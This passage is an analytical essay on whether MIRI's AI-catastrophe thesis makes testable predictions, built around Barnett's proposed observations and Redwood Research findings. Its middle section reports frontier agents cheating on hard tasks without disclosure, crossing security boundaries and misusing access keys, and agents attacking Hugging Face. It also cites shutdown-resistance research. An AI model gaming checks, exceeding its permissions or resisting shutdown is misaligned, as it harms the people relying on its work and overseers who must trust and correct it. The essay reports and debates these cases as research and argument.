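Yudkowsky usually answers that endpoints are easier to predict than the steps leading to them. His defenders have pointed out, for example, that a weak chess player can't predict the moves of Stockfish, a leading chess program, but can predict that it will win. They have also noted that nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but the chance that it lasts an hour is less than one in a billion billion.

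These examples show that such predictions are possible. But people know the atom's half-life because someone measured many similar atoms, and they trust Stockfish because it has won many games. One critic pointed out that a forecast of the climate in 2100 also comes with forecasts for 2040 and 2070. Similarly, an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky before then. A theory should usually predict at least some of what happens before the end.

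Another defender argued that people who worry about AI made many testable predictions against those who thought general AI wouldn't be possible in their lifetimes or would be a mere tool, but have none against optimists who also expect powerful, independent AIs and think these will be friendly. The defender reasoned that if the two theories agree about everything people can observe beforehand, the optimists' theory is just as untestable. A reader objected that some theories are easier to disprove than others, as "the sky is green" is easier to disprove than "the sky may or may not be green", which can't be false.

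How much this matters depends on how confident someone is that AI will cause disaster. Barnett had the impression that several people at MIRI put the chance of extinction this century above 80% unless the world pauses AI development, while he put it below 20%. The claim that disaster is merely possible would need much less support than either estimate.

Alex Turner argued that the thesis must have been testable all along, because MIRI's writers had become more confident over time. A consistent reasoner can gain confidence from an event only if other outcomes would have reduced it. For example, if someone gives a theory an 80% chance, and one of two equally likely results would raise that to 90%, the other must lower it to 70%. Yudkowsky treated the success of deep learning as very bad news, so by this reasoning he should be able to say what would have been good news. He has given one small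 example, which is that powerful AIs might do their essential reasoning in readable sentences.

### Barnett's two observations

In 2024, Barnett tried to get a more definite answer by asking Yudkowsky whether either of two observations would contradict Yudkowsky's theory. Barnett thought the most charitable reading was that Yudkowsky expected wishes to go wrong only with systems far beyond GPT-4. On that reading, the evidence so far would not contradict the theory, but Barnett wanted to know how capable a system would have to be before wishes started to go wrong.

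In the first observation, an AI does long computer tasks as well as a person in the top 1%. It can learn to play Minecraft well in a few hours, work in various remote jobs, and pursue goals over several months. It generally does what people mean, doesn't blatantly disobey them, and lets them shut it down or change it however they like.

In the second, AIs do much of the economy's work, including scientific research. This leads to nanotechnology so advanced that shops sell strawberries identical down to their cells, and humanity is still alive.

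The strawberries would be a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who hold that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. They could reply that the AIs in this story weren't superintelligent. The test is also lopsided, because people would survive to see the result only if the theory failed.

The first observation is more useful because it could come earlier, and some of the proponents' claims seem to rule it out. Soares argued in 2023 that a system able to finish long tasks will behave as if it wants things, since it has to keep steering towards a result despite obstacles. *AGI Ruin* argues that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown. Together, these claims imply that the AI in Barnett's first observation shouldn't appear without some new method.

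By late 2026 it hadn't clearly done so. Redwood Research found that Opus 4.6 kept working longer than Opus 4.5 but still tended to stop well before it ran out of room for more text. Neither model could be trusted with a project of several months. On very hard tasks they quite often cheated without making it clear, and they sometimes crossed security boundaries or used access keys they shouldn't have. Newer agents are more persistent, but the ones that attacked Hugging Face in July knew they were exceeding their task, which is disobedience by any ordinary standard.

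The evidence on shutdown is mixed. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. But companies still stop and retrain their models when they choose to, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

This doesn't confirm the thesis, because the observation requires an AI more capable than the ones Redwood Research described. It also gives Barnett little support, since some of the most persistent agents so far have been among the least obedient. Redwood Research saw no coherent hidden goals behind the cheating and blamed training that rewards work for looking successful when graders can't easily check it.

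Redwood Research also made the kind of dated forecast that Barnett wanted from MIRI. It gave about a 70% chance that this misconduct would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone, on tasks as demanding for the AIs of that time as these were for Opus. It thought similar misconduct very likely to persist in work that even experts can't easily check. If misconduct persists only in such work, that will fit the expectation that ordinary engineering breaks down when plans become too hard to supervise. If it disappears there too, MIRI's position will look considerably weaker.

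In 2023, Barnett asked for a kind of moral reflection that models would still lack in 2028. Soares gave a specific example, allowing that if a model trained only on pre-1990 text invented something like coherent extrapolated volition, this would be at least some evidence against him. But he considered this a loose test, so a model's failure to do it wouldn't support him much.

### Refinement or retreat

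People often improve a theory by stating it more carefully, which can look much like revising it to avoid contrary evidence. Three questions help distinguish the two.

The first test is whether the later claim was already in the earlier text. The claim that an AI may understand people without caring about them clearly appears in both Bensinger's 2013 essay and Soares's 2016 abstract. Yudkowsky has used a looser version of this test. He wrote that if someone had asked him in 2007 whether a superintelligence could predict what people would say about the burning building, he would have answered "OBVIOUSLY yes". He probably would have, but saying so later is weaker evidence than having written it at the time.

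A restatement can repeat one old claim accurately and leave out another, so it also matters whether the writer has given anything up. In 2017 Soares blamed the broom's flood first on what Mickey's objective left out, whereas Bensinger's later explanation is about how hard it is to make any limited task safe to maximise. Bensinger has also said that MIRI should have been more explicit about inner alignment. Dropping a claim that events have made doubtful is fine as long as the writer says so, which Bensinger did for language but not for the broom.

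Finally, the later claim should rule something out. "An AI might know what people want and not care" doesn't, because it describes only a possibility. The claim that current methods can't make an AI care would be false if those methods produced one that did, but people can't test this until they agree on how to distinguish an AI that cares from one that acts as if it does. Soares's claim about long tasks is easier to check because it is about behaviour.

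Critics should have to answer the same questions. Barnett's 2023 post was mainly about whether GPT-4 could serve as a description of human values. A year later he put more weight on models doing what users mean, a claim the post had also made. His prediction about the cauldron could have failed but didn't. The further claim that developers can keep making AIs safer by finding and fixing problems is harder to refute, because he and his co-writers didn't say how many incidents, or how bad an incident, would change their minds.
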